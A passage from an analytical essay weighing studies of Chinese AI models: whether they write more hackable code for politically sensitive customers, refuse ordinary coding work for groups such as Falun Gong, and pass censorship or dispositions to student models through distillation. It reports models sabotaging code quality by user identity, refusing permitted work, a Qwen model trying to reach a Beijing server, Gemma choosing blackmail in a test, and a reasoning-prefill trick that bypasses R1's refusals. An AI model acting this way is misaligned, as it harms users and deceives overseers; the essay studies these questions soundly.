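The Tibet result is weaker evidence than it looks alone because it is one of 120 comparisons. With 250 replies in each group, a difference of 8.2 percentage points has a p-value of about 0.03, and six of 120 comparisons should fall below 0.05 by chance. CrowdStrike reports that several phrases had statistically significant effects, but not how many or whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. It names Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet as subjects that made the code less secure. A consistent effect across all phrases mentioning one of them would be much stronger evidence than the single Tibet figure, but CrowdStrike hasn't published the rates needed to check for one.

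In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community centre. R1 included sign-up forms and an administrator's panel but no code to check who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and read users' data. Every repetition had severe flaws, and in 35 percent of them R1 hashed passwords insecurely or not at all. (Hashing scrambles stored passwords so that a thief can't read them.) Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much less severe ones. CrowdStrike doesn't give the number of repetitions or the rates for the fan club. The Uyghur prompt also contained several sensitive terms, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

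Booz Allen's figure of 130 percent is the largest of the three and the hardest to interpret. It measures the change in a score that combines several ways of finding flaws, so it can't be converted into a share of vulnerable programs. Its technical appendix lists 3,389 runs with five models, but the company scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, mainly because of refusals. Spread evenly over the five models and 27 phrases, that is seven or eight programs per pairing across all tasks. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times but doesn't say how many programs produced the 130 percent figure. If the number is similarly small, a few bad programs could account for much of the increase.

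In the same test, the score rose by 20 percent for MiniMax M2.5 and 5 percent for DeepSeek V4-Pro, stayed the same for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. It is hard to tell whether any of these changes are real without knowing how much the scores vary between identical runs. Booz Allen included neutral customers, such as a restaurant and a hobby photographer, which could have provided a measure of that variation, but its charts compare the government phrase only with no phrase.

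Luria's measurement is the most convincing. The task comes from BaxBench, a public benchmark that runs each finished app and attacks it with ready-made exploits, so an app counts as hackable only if an attack succeeds. No AI judge has to decide what looks dangerous. For the main comparison, the test statistic is

z = (0.70 − 0.59) / √(2 × 0.645 × 0.355 / 190) ≈ 2.2,

where 0.645 is the share of hackable apps in both groups combined and 0.355 is the rest. Chance would produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in 40.

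That holds only if Luria had chosen this comparison beforehand. Hirundo used eleven coding tasks, but Luria's headline security results all come from this one. Luria uses the other ten only to check that the altered model still builds working apps. If Hirundo looked for a gap on all eleven and reported the clearest, the probability of finding one this large by chance rises to about one in four. The three headline gaps also come from different comparisons. Apps for the American contractor were more often hackable than those for the Chinese one. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 percent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. When the prompt also asked for secure code, apps for the American contractor were 27 percent more likely to be hackable than those for neutral customers, with 70 apps per phrase.

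A defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group are also extreme cases. An effect that appears for them may be too small to notice for an American bank or shop, the kind of case that would matter to most Qwen3-Coder users in the United States.

### What Hirundo's alteration adds

Luria reports that none of the three gaps remained after Hirundo removed the model's "CCP alignment" from its weights, and calls this proof that the weights contain the vulnerability. CrowdStrike had already left little doubt about that by testing published weights on its own machines. The new claim is that political training causes the gaps, since they disappeared when the "CCP alignment" was removed.

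The numbers don't establish this yet. Even if the main gap fell from 11 points to zero, the change would be only about 1.6 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a change that large about one time in nine. A gap selected for being large also tends to shrink when researchers measure it again, regardless of any change to the model. All three gaps closed, which is further evidence, but they share some of the same apps, so they aren't independent. The case would be stronger if Hirundo altered another copy of Qwen3-Coder in a way unrelated to politics and its gaps stayed open.

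An altered model that treated all users equally could still write insecure code for everyone. The original model's apps for a Chinese contractor were hackable 59 percent of the time.

### Refusals of ordinary coding work

The evidence that political training can stop a model from writing code is stronger. R1 refused 45 percent of CrowdStrike's requests to write code for Falun Gong, although the tasks were ordinary. Western models almost always wrote the code. R1's reasoning sometimes noted that the group was sensitive, said it would focus on the technical work and laid out a detailed plan, but the reply said only that it couldn't assist. This contrasts with the empty reasoning sections that Naseh and colleagues found, and it suggests that the refusal can take effect after the reasoning ends.

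Refusals of this kind are consistent with censorship being a self-contained addition to the model, since a mechanism that reacts to the words "Falun Gong" would react to them in a coding request too. They also make code quality harder to compare. If R1 refuses nearly half of the requests, the code it does write may come from a different mix of tasks than the baseline's.

Booz Allen's refusal figures are weaker evidence about unrelated work, because most of its requests were themselves political, such as building an FBI platform for Chinese whistleblowers. MiniMax refused 80 percent of these requests, Qwen3-Coder 54 percent, Kimi 32 percent, DeepSeek 8 percent and Claude 2 percent. Booz Allen paired each request with a version about Russia and says that every Chinese model refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian one "in all cases". That is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's 8 percent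 refusal rate.

### Design, side effect or ordinary association

Luria compares the behaviour to a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears, and describes the earlier Booz Allen and CrowdStrike studies as early evidence of backdoors, though neither company claimed that. Booz Allen found no backdoors and says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, and CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Sabotage would also be an odd explanation for Luria's result, because it would work only when customers named themselves in the system prompt and would add 11 percentage points to a rate that was already 59 percent for Chinese contractors. The figures give no sign of sabotage, but they don't rule it out, because a small increase is harder to detect than a large one.

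A case from the same month shows how easily training can produce behaviour that looks planned. The Canadian developer Cohere reported that a new Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a security test. Outside researchers thought the model had probably been trained on exercises that stored files on Alibaba's cloud, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server*.

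CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is a side effect of political training. If R1 learned to respond to words such as "Uyghurs" with official hostility, it may have linked those words with bad behaviour in general, including in code. CrowdStrike suggests that this is *emergent misalignment*, in which training for a narrow purpose makes a model behave badly elsewhere. The idea fits sensitive groups better than American government agencies, which Chinese content rules do not single out. Explaining the results for those agencies would require a broader preference for China, like the one that Bladon and Bent found in Qwen 2.5's assistant but not in its base model. A different Qwen model also showed the largest change in Booz Allen's test.

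Indecision about whether to refuse could have a similar effect. When asked for missile-telemetry code, MiniMax cited a rule against military work in its reasoning but wrote the program anyway, with six references to software libraries that don't exist. An American company might have written the same rule, so weak code of this kind need not come from political training. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen both included the Islamic State, a group that any developer might train a model to avoid, among the hypothetical customers in their tests. If the code for it was just as weak, general reluctance would be a better explanation than Chinese politics, but neither company has published that result.

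Associations learned from ordinary text might also be enough to change the code a model writes. Public code ranges from professional systems to weekend projects, and a phrase about the customer can lead a model to imitate either. Volunteers build the websites of many small campaign groups, so a model might imitate amateur work when it writes for a Uyghur centre. A football fan club should then have the same effect, but CrowdStrike found that its sites were less badly flawed. The explanation also does little to account for any difference between the code written for two defence contractors from different countries.

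Another CrowdStrike finding could help separate these causes. CrowdStrike saw nearly the same results in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, though the effects were often more extreme. Meta pretrained that model, so DeepSeek's own pretraining text can't be directly responsible. Either Llama already wrote worse code for these customers, or it learned to from R1. Testing the original Llama with the same phrases would show which.

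It is still uncertain whether the effect is real, because selection could account for much of what the companies have published. If it is real, the most plausible cause for the sensitive groups is a side effect of political training. Kimi's results also count against any simple link between political refusals and worse code. Kimi refused about a third of Booz Allen's political requests, yet its code for the US government was no worse, and according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), it had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, including Claude.

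### Commercial interests and missing comparisons

All three companies sell something that these findings make more attractive. CrowdStrike sells security products, and Hirundo sells the kind of alteration it tested. Booz Allen advises the US government, and its report calls for a ban on untrusted models in government and critical infrastructure and advertises the company's ability to evaluate them. These commercial interests make outside checks more important, though they don't make the results wrong. The anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no independent replication of Hirundo's study and no response from the Qwen team as of 1 November. The four Chinese developers in Booz Allen's study did not respond to Fox News either.

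The companies have also published little about American models. CrowdStrike tested Western open models with all its phrases but reported only their baselines. According to Lawfare, one of these was 16 percent, close to R1's 19 percent. That leaves Booz Allen's test of Claude, whose score improved by 18 percent when the customer was the US government. If the change is real, the customer's identity affects an American model's code too. Claude might write better code for government work. It might also write worse code for a Chinese ministry, which would be the opposite of what Qwen is accused of.

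A convincing replication would use Luria's method of attacking finished apps, on all eleven tasks, with the comparisons fixed in advance. It would need about 400 apps per customer, twice Luria's number, for a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 59 and 70 percent. It would also need to include several neutral customers, to measure how much the rate varies for nonpolitical reasons, and to have American models write apps for the same customers.

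Researchers could test whether political training causes the gap by fine-tuning two copies of a model that doesn't show it, one on Chinese set answers and the other on equally repetitive answers about something harmless. If only the first copy then wrote weaker code for a bank in Tibet, the effects of political training would have spread to unrelated work. If both copies did, the cause would be repetitive fine-tuning, whatever its subject.

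## Whether censorship passes from a teacher model to its student

The Llama model that CrowdStrike tested may have learned to write weaker code from its teacher, R1, and it could have learned political censorship too. A student can end up censored in three ways. It may train on the teacher's censored answers and learn to copy them. It may train only on the teacher's answers about unrelated subjects and become censored anyway, which is called subliminal transfer. Or its starting model may already have been censored, so the censorship need not have come from the teacher. Testing only the finished student can't show which of these happened.

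### DeepSeek's six distilled models

DeepSeek fine-tuned four Qwen and two Llama students on about 800,000 examples. Naseh and colleagues gave all six the 10,030 prompts that R1 censors, and the students censored almost none of them, from 0.15 percent for the 70B Llama to 0.30 percent for the 32B Qwen. Most of the prompts they did censor concerned Tiananmen. When asked how questions about Tiananmen Square affect "virtual citizen credits", one student introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 in its reasoning section, then refused in R1's stock words. Naseh and colleagues think a few censored answers may have slipped into the training examples.

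Cyberey and Evans got a very different result from three of the same Qwen students, which refused up to 44 percent of sensitive prompts and usually skipped their reasoning. The choice of prompts explains some of the difference. Cyberey and Evans took theirs from two public collections. One contained prompts selected partly because an older Qwen model refused them. The other appears to be the collection that Naseh and colleagues rejected because so many of its prompts were harmful.

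How each group started the model's reply may matter more. R1 and its students place their reasoning after an opening marker. If the software supplies only the marker, as Cyberey and Evans did, a student can end its reasoning immediately and go straight to the answer. DeepSeek recommends adding a line break after the marker, which makes the model reason. Naseh and colleagues used DeepSeek's recommended setting for randomness, and if they also added the line break, the student models they tested had to reason before answering.

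Cyberey and Evans' figures can be used to calculate how often the students refused sensitive prompts with and without reasoning.

| Student | Refused when it skipped its reasoning | Refused when it reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 41% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 42% | 4% |
| Qwen 32B | 56% | 8% |

The prompts that the students reasoned about may have been milder, so the table probably exaggerates the effect of reasoning. But Naseh and colleagues found a similar effect in the full R1. When they started its reasoning section with "Okay, the user is asking", repeating the phrase if necessary, R1 answered 97.86 percent of the prompts it had censored. The students probably learned R1's censorship, but a small change in the software can hide it.

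The students must have learned to leave the reasoning section empty from DeepSeek's examples, because the Qwen 2.5 models had no such section. They skipped their reasoning on no more than 3 percent of harmless requests, so they had learned to do it on particular subjects. It is harder to tell where they learned what to say after skipping it, because Cyberey and Evans didn't test the Qwen models before distillation. Some of the official phrases could have come from Alibaba.

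Students built on Llama are more informative about whether censorship passes from teacher to student, since Meta had no reason to train its models to protect the Chinese government. Rager and colleagues found that a compressed, Llama-based version of R1 1776 left its reasoning section empty and apologised when asked about Tiananmen, as R1 does. That behaviour most likely came from R1's outputs.

### How few censored answers are enough

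Naseh and colleagues also deliberately trained a student on censored answers, fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 reasoning examples and up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 of these answers, the student censored its responses to 191 of 200 new prompts about Taiwan (95.5 percent). With ten, the rate was 82 percent, and it rose to 98.5 percent when the researchers replaced those ten answers with one fixed refusal.

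The student's scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those tests wouldn't have noticed the censorship. But the student also began to censor other sensitive subjects and to skip its reasoning on some ordinary science questions.

Thirty answers made up about 3 percent of this training set but would make up less than 0.004 percent of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. The experiment doesn't show whether the number of censored answers or their share matters more. The student was also a Chinese assistant, so the added answers may have strengthened habits it already had. Repeating the experiment with Llama would show how much of the effect depended on starting with Qwen.

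### A finance model taught by DeepSeek

A July 2026 study by the company CTGT tested whether a student model can become censored without training on censored answers. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the study on the forum Hacker News (as cgorlla) in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach finance to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The method inserts a hint where the student's reasoning goes wrong, then trains the student on the next 100 tokens of the corrected reasoning.

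CTGT measured censorship with 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and one about something comparable elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine of the early 1930s in Soviet Ukraine. A model that is cautious about all atrocities should treat both questions alike, so a gap within the pairs is better evidence of political censorship than a refusal alone. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated at 0.948 with 96 human scores. V4 Flash had a gap of 45.45 points on the main political pairs, while every student's gap stayed within one point of its starting model's.

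In an example from Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, V4 Flash responded that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. The student responded that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

Some readers of Gorlla's post thought the result was obvious, because the training data contained nothing sensitive about China. One compared it to training a model on forestry and finding that it hadn't learned to censor. Gorlla replied that his team had expected the result but wanted data to support it, since most companies distil models for one narrow task. Another participant pointed out that political questions had to be left out of the data to test for subliminal transfer, because otherwise the student could have copied the answers.

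The amount of training is a bigger problem. A critic in the same discussion quoted CTGT's write-up as listing 220 training prompts, 176 examples based on the student's own attempts and 181 completed answers. That may be too little training to pass on any unrelated trait, even one that spreads easily. CTGT could check by giving a copy of GPT-OSS-120B a harmless trait, using that copy as the teacher and seeing whether the student picks up the trait from the same amount of finance data.

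### Why unrelated outputs can carry a trait

Gorlla says that research on subliminal transfer predicts CTGT's result. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers came to like owls too. The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. In a summary published by Anthropic, the researchers warn that filtering may not prevent it, because subtle statistical patterns that a reader could not recognise seem to carry the trait. The paper has since appeared in *Nature*, according to an editor's note on Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*.

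A short calculation shows why the starting model matters. Suppose that teacher and student both start with weights θ₀, and that acquiring the trait changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

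δ = η JᵀJΔ,

and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

δ · Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer, whatever the prompt is about. If the student starts with different weights, Δ describes a change to another network and the argument no longer works. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B are different networks, so this kind of transfer shouldn't be expected between them.

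Whether a trait passes to the student also depends on how strong it is in the teacher. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) used steering to weaken the safety behaviour of two teachers by different amounts, then trained students only on benign data. With Llama 2 as the teacher, they found a sharp threshold, beyond which the transfer ratios were 0.25 and 0.32. A student may therefore show a teacher's habit only if that habit is pronounced.

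### Refusals that depend on a trigger

Political censorship also differs from a liking for owls because it appears only on certain subjects. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) studied a similarly conditional behavior in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained two small teachers to refuse whenever a prompt contained a trigger, then distilled them into students using number sequences or ordinary instructions. Some students trained on the teacher's text and others on its next-token probabilities. The table shows how often the students refused prompts containing the trigger that transferred best.

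| Student | Text, numbers | Text, instructions | Probabilities, numbers | Probabilities, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.5% | 3.0% | 9.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 4B | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 56.5% |

The students trained on text refused about 1 percent of these prompts on average, hardly more than before training, although their teachers refused at least 99 percent. Students trained to match their teachers' probabilities on ordinary instructions refused 57.5 percent on average, even though none of the students saw an example of a triggered refusal.

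The trigger probably explains why. It combined common words, such as "name", "difference" and "many", which also occur separately in ordinary prompts. Suppose one of these words raises the teacher's probability of starting with an apology from almost zero to 1 percent. Only about one in a hundred written answers would then start with an apology, but the increase would appear in the probabilities every time.

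The transfer of broad knowledge depended less on the method. When Mansurov and colleagues trained the teachers on questions from a difficult science test, students improved on that test whether they learned from the teachers' text or probabilities. The average gains were only 2 to 5 percentage points, so they are weaker evidence than the refusal results.

R1's political refusals resemble these triggered refusals, so an American model trained on DeepSeek's written answers to narrow technical questions probably has little risk of picking them up. The risk would be greater if the company trained its model to match DeepSeek's output probabilities, which it can do because it has DeepSeek's weights.

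### Traits that cross between model families

A more general disposition can pass from teacher to student through text even when the two start from different models. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to pursue its objective despite risks to people, and another to avoid those risks. Both copies then answered the same science and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. Student models trained on one copy's answers then had to choose between pursuing an objective and avoiding a risk of human harm. Qwen 2.5 7B avoided the harm 59 percent of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31 percent after learning from the other. For IBM's Granite, the rates were 52 and 28 percent.

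About 2 percent of the tokens in the answers accounted for a large part of the difference. In place of each of these tokens, the other teacher would have chosen a different one, often an ordinary word such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these tokens out of training narrowed the difference by 28 percent for Qwen and 64 percent for Granite, compared with leaving out the same number of random tokens. The students also picked up the disposition, though less strongly, when they wrote the answers themselves and the teacher only scored them.

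The effect was weaker when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, and almost absent with Granite. The students' refusals of harmful requests did not shift consistently, but the teachers barely differed in those refusals, so they had little difference to pass on.

### A censored Qwen as teacher

The strongest evidence against generalising from CTGT's study is an informal report published shortly before it, *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026). Conmy had Qwen3.5-9B answer 20,000 prompts like those used to train the American model Olmo 3, then trained a Llama base model with 3 billion parameters on the answers. A classifier flagged only four examples as sensitive about China, and Conmy removed them. On the 90 questions that Casademunt and colleagues used, the student still denied about 35 percent of the documented facts, compared with about 44 percent for the teacher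 and about 1 percent for the Llama model before this training.

The comparison with the untrained Llama probably overstates the transfer. A base model may ramble without denying anything, and a small model newly trained to answer confidently will get some facts wrong whichever teacher it learned from. Conmy puts the honest baselines at about 5 percent. If those baselines include Llamas trained by honest teachers on the same prompts, ordinary mistakes can't explain most of the 35 percent.

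Conmy also tried adding 660 prompts about China. The student's rate of denial rose to 48 percent when the answers came from Qwen and fell to about 5 percent when they came from Google's Gemma 3. Adding honest answers almost eliminated the transfer, which had persisted after the few sensitive examples were removed.

Conmy's and CTGT's results may differ because their student models were different. Conmy's student was a base model that learned to be an assistant from Qwen's answers on a wide range of subjects. CTGT's student was already a finished assistant with its own way of answering political questions, and it was trained on a few hundred examples about finance.

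Conmy doesn't know what caused the transfer. Subliminal transfer seems unlikely because the models have different starting weights. Early follow-up work by Helena Casademunt and Anton de la Fuente suggests that more general political content may be responsible. If Qwen's answers about protests or governments elsewhere taught the student to defend the authorities, the training data were related to the censorship, and the filter screened for the wrong subject.

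Transfer between model families also varies with the trait and the student. In a test scenario, Gemma 4 chose blackmail almost every time. After training on Gemma's answers, Nvidia's Nemotron model chose it in 26 percent of runs, up from about 5 percent, while a Qwen student chose it in at most 1 percent. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, which Conmy's work builds on, found that a Gemini model got its confusion about the date and its tendency to blackmail largely from its teacher.

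### Students that start out censored

Conmy used Llama because the base version of Qwen3.5-9B already showed a good deal of Chinese censorship. That base model is also unusually likely to identify itself as Qwen, which Conmy takes as a sign that the later part of its pretraining included assistant conversations. An American company that builds on this base model may get the Chinese government's answers about Taiwan even if the teacher model is American.

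Gorlla thinks transfer is most likely when a Chinese model teaches a student built on a Chinese base, and CTGT plans to test this with Qwen. It will be hard to tell whether any censorship in the student came from the teacher or was already in the base without a second student built on the same base and trained by an uncensored teacher.

### American teachers and Chinese students

Tang and Yen's experiment suggests that a Chinese model could absorb some of Claude's general attitudes from its coding answers, even if nobody had asked Claude a moral question. Later training wouldn't necessarily remove them. When Tang and Yen trained their student models further to prefer safer choices, those taught by the risk-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than those taught by the original Qwen. The difference also remained when another model rewrote the teacher's answers.

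Chinese developers mostly get text from American models, not token probabilities. If Mansurov and colleagues' results apply, their models should pick up an American model's general manner more readily than its narrower refusals. A Chinese model trained on code written by Claude might become similarly cautious about harm without learning to refuse requests for song lyrics.

The analogy with censorship is weakest on the student's starting point. Llama hardly ever denied the facts about Tiananmen before it was trained as a student, so if it denies them afterwards, it must have learned to do so during that training. A Chinese base model, however, may already have picked up American opinions from English text, so the finished assistant didn't necessarily get them from an American teacher.

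Tang and Yen also deliberately made two teachers that differed sharply in one disposition. American and Chinese teachers may differ much less in general values, so there would be less to pass on. Each student in Tang and Yen's study had only one teacher, whereas a Chinese developer may mix the outputs of several and then train the model with reinforcement learning.

### R1 and R1 1776 as matched teachers

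None of these studies compares two teachers that are nearly identical apart from their political training. R1 and R1 1776 would be a good pair, since Perplexity made one by retraining the other. Researchers could have both answer the same prompts, then train identical copies of a Llama base model, a Qwen base model and a finished American assistant on each set of answers. For each type of student, the measure of transfer would be

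T = C(student of R1) − C(student of R1 1776),

where C is the share of documented facts that the student denies or leaves out. The subtraction would remove most of the effects of the starting model and of ordinary mistakes.

The researchers would repeat this with three training sets, each with the same number of examples. One would include political questions about China, one would include political questions only about other countries, and one would have no politics. Some students would train on text and others on probabilities. Every condition would need several training runs, because Nemotron's blackmail rate varied from 21 to 31 percent across three runs. The tests should be in both Chinese and English. In Conmy's tests, MiniMax M3 was surprisingly honest in English but much more censored when asked the same questions in Chinese, and a student might inherit that difference.

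If R1's students were more censored even when their training data contained no politics, the cause would be subliminal transfer. If they were more censored only when the data included the politics of other countries, they would be generalising from how R1 writes about governments. If they were more censored only when the data included R1's answers about China, removing those answers would prevent the extra censorship.

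## How far the general values come from American models' outputs

A model trained on another model's answers can pick up its general disposition, even when the answers are about unrelated subjects. Chinese models could therefore have acquired American values by training on the outputs of ChatGPT or Claude. Whether they did depends on what their developers trained them on, and on whether the same values would have appeared without those outputs.

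### What the American companies allege

OpenAI made the first accusation soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, announcing that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). In February 2026 OpenAI went further in a memo to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describing DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work. The company had also detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026).

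Later that month, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic matched the accounts to the companies using IP addresses and request data, and says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven Chinese laboratories and gives much larger numbers.

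| Laboratory | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | What it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe rewrites |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | Coding, tool use |
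| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Reasoning, later cyber skills |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Coding sessions, grading of answers |

The seventh laboratory, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers.

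Almost everything in the last column is a skill, but some of what the laboratories collected may have been more varied. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, then showed the customers Claude's replies and saved at least some for training. If customers were asking for ordinary advice, those replies would be a more likely source of general values than millions of coding exercises. DeepSeek also forwarded requests, but it picked them from users of coding software.

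The US government has endorsed the accusations. The White House made a similar complaint in April (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory against six Chinese companies. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). They said DeepSeek's campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok began in late 2024. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). In July OpenAI's president had said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

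### Denials, and what they leave out

The companies have mostly stayed silent. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's February claims when TechInformed reported the claims, and none of the six companies in the advisory answered requests for comment. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless, but also defended distillation as a common practice that American companies use themselves. The ministry had argued much the same in July about Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

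Some independent researchers also objected in July that the US government had shown no evidence for its claims about Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic's September report is more detailed, but outsiders still can't inspect the logs.

DeepSeek has disclosed more about its training data. In a statement in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company said that the base model shared by V3 and R1 was trained on "plain web pages and e-books" and no synthetic data, meaning text deliberately generated by a model. It acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but denied intentionally adding such answers in the last phase of pretraining.

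DeepSeek also told peer reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The reviewers were assessing the *Nature* paper on R1, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The paper acknowledges that the pretraining data could have unintentionally included other companies' model outputs, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports.

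These statements cover pretraining and reasoning examples, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that DeepSeek also fine-tuned R1 on examples that did not involve reasoning. An assistant would learn from ordinary questions and answers how to respond to someone thinking about divorce. In its denials, DeepSeek does not say who or what wrote those questions and answers, and it does not mention Claude. DeepSeek did not publish its training data with the paper, so readers can't check the denials or fill in what they omit.

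OpenAI and Anthropic have a stake in the accusation because they sell closed models that compete with free Chinese ones. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions, and Anthropic used its February report to argue for them. If Chinese progress came largely from copying, it doesn't show that restrictions on chip exports have failed.

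These interests give the companies a reason to exaggerate how many skills Chinese laboratories took, but not how many values. Anthropic warns, among other things, that distilled models lack Claude's safeguards, and the danger would seem smaller if they had absorbed Claude's caution. By September, Anthropic said flatly that the safeguards "do not transfer". Even if that is right, safeguards against misuse are only part of what a model could learn from Claude. A distilled model could help with a cyberattack and still express views it learned from Claude on honesty or corporal punishment.

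### Amounts and dates

Lambert argued in Interconnects that DeepSeek's use of Claude was too small to have more than a negligible effect on its next model. He relied on the February figure of 150,000 exchanges, which he thought were probably the work of a small team. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens. He considered this enough to improve a model meaningfully, because the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, a model he worked on, contained 20 billion.

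At the same length per exchange, DeepSeek's share would be 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens. That may not be much for teaching a model to code, but it is roughly 30 to 70 times what Nous used to change Qwen's political answers. However, Nous chose its examples for that purpose, while DeepSeek mostly wanted reasoning and grades. The September figures also make Lambert's argument about volume outdated, because at its July rate DeepSeek would have passed 150,000 exchanges in a little over four hours.

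Those later exchanges are the best documented, but they can't explain the values that researchers had already measured. Haslett and colleagues surveyed Chinese models in 2025 and found that Qwen3, released that April, already leaned towards American answers on moral foundations. The American agencies date Alibaba's distillation of Claude and GPT-5 to late 2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, so even a campaign that began in late 2024 would have had little time to affect it. Earlier copying may have gone undetected.

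### Claude's reported part in the censorship

The February report also complicates the idea that these models combine American values with Chinese censorship. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe alternatives" to queries about subjects such as dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably did this to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics, but it gave no examples and did not say how many there were.

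An "alternative" to a sensitive query could be an acceptable reply to it or a harmless question to replace it. Lambert takes it to mean a reply. DeepSeek could have fine-tuned a model directly on such replies, in which case Claude would have written some of the model's evasions. If the alternatives were questions, they could have taught the model to change the subject.

A small number of exchanges could have been enough to train a model to censor. In Naseh and colleagues' experiment, 30 censored answers were enough to make a student model censor its answers to nearly all new questions about Taiwan. But Anthropic doesn't say when the exchanges took place or which model, if any, DeepSeek trained on them, so they may have had nothing to do with the censorship in R1.

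If Anthropic is right, an American model helped to produce Chinese censorship. DeepSeek would still be responsible for the policy, since it wrote the prompts and decided how to use the results. But one could no longer assume that a model's American-sounding behavior came from American companies and its censorship from Chinese ones. That assumption was already doubtful, because R1 uses the stock language of American safety training when it refuses to discuss Tiananmen.

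### Five possible sources

The simplest explanation for the general values is English pretraining text. A model could absorb attitudes from it without training on any output from ChatGPT or Claude.

Chatbot text on the web is a different source, even though it reaches the model in the same way. DeepSeek concedes that V3's base model was trained on web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. A model can learn from an American model's outputs this way without anyone copying them on purpose.

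Developers also publish *instruction datasets*, which pair prompts with good answers, and *preference datasets*, which record which of two replies people or models judged better. Anyone can download them, as Microsoft did with Tulu 3's safety examples. A Chinese laboratory that did the same could adopt American standards of refusal without prompting Claude. If American models wrote the answers, this would be indirect distillation.

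Deliberate distillation, which the American companies allege, would give the laboratory more control over what its model learned, since it could choose the teacher model and the prompts.

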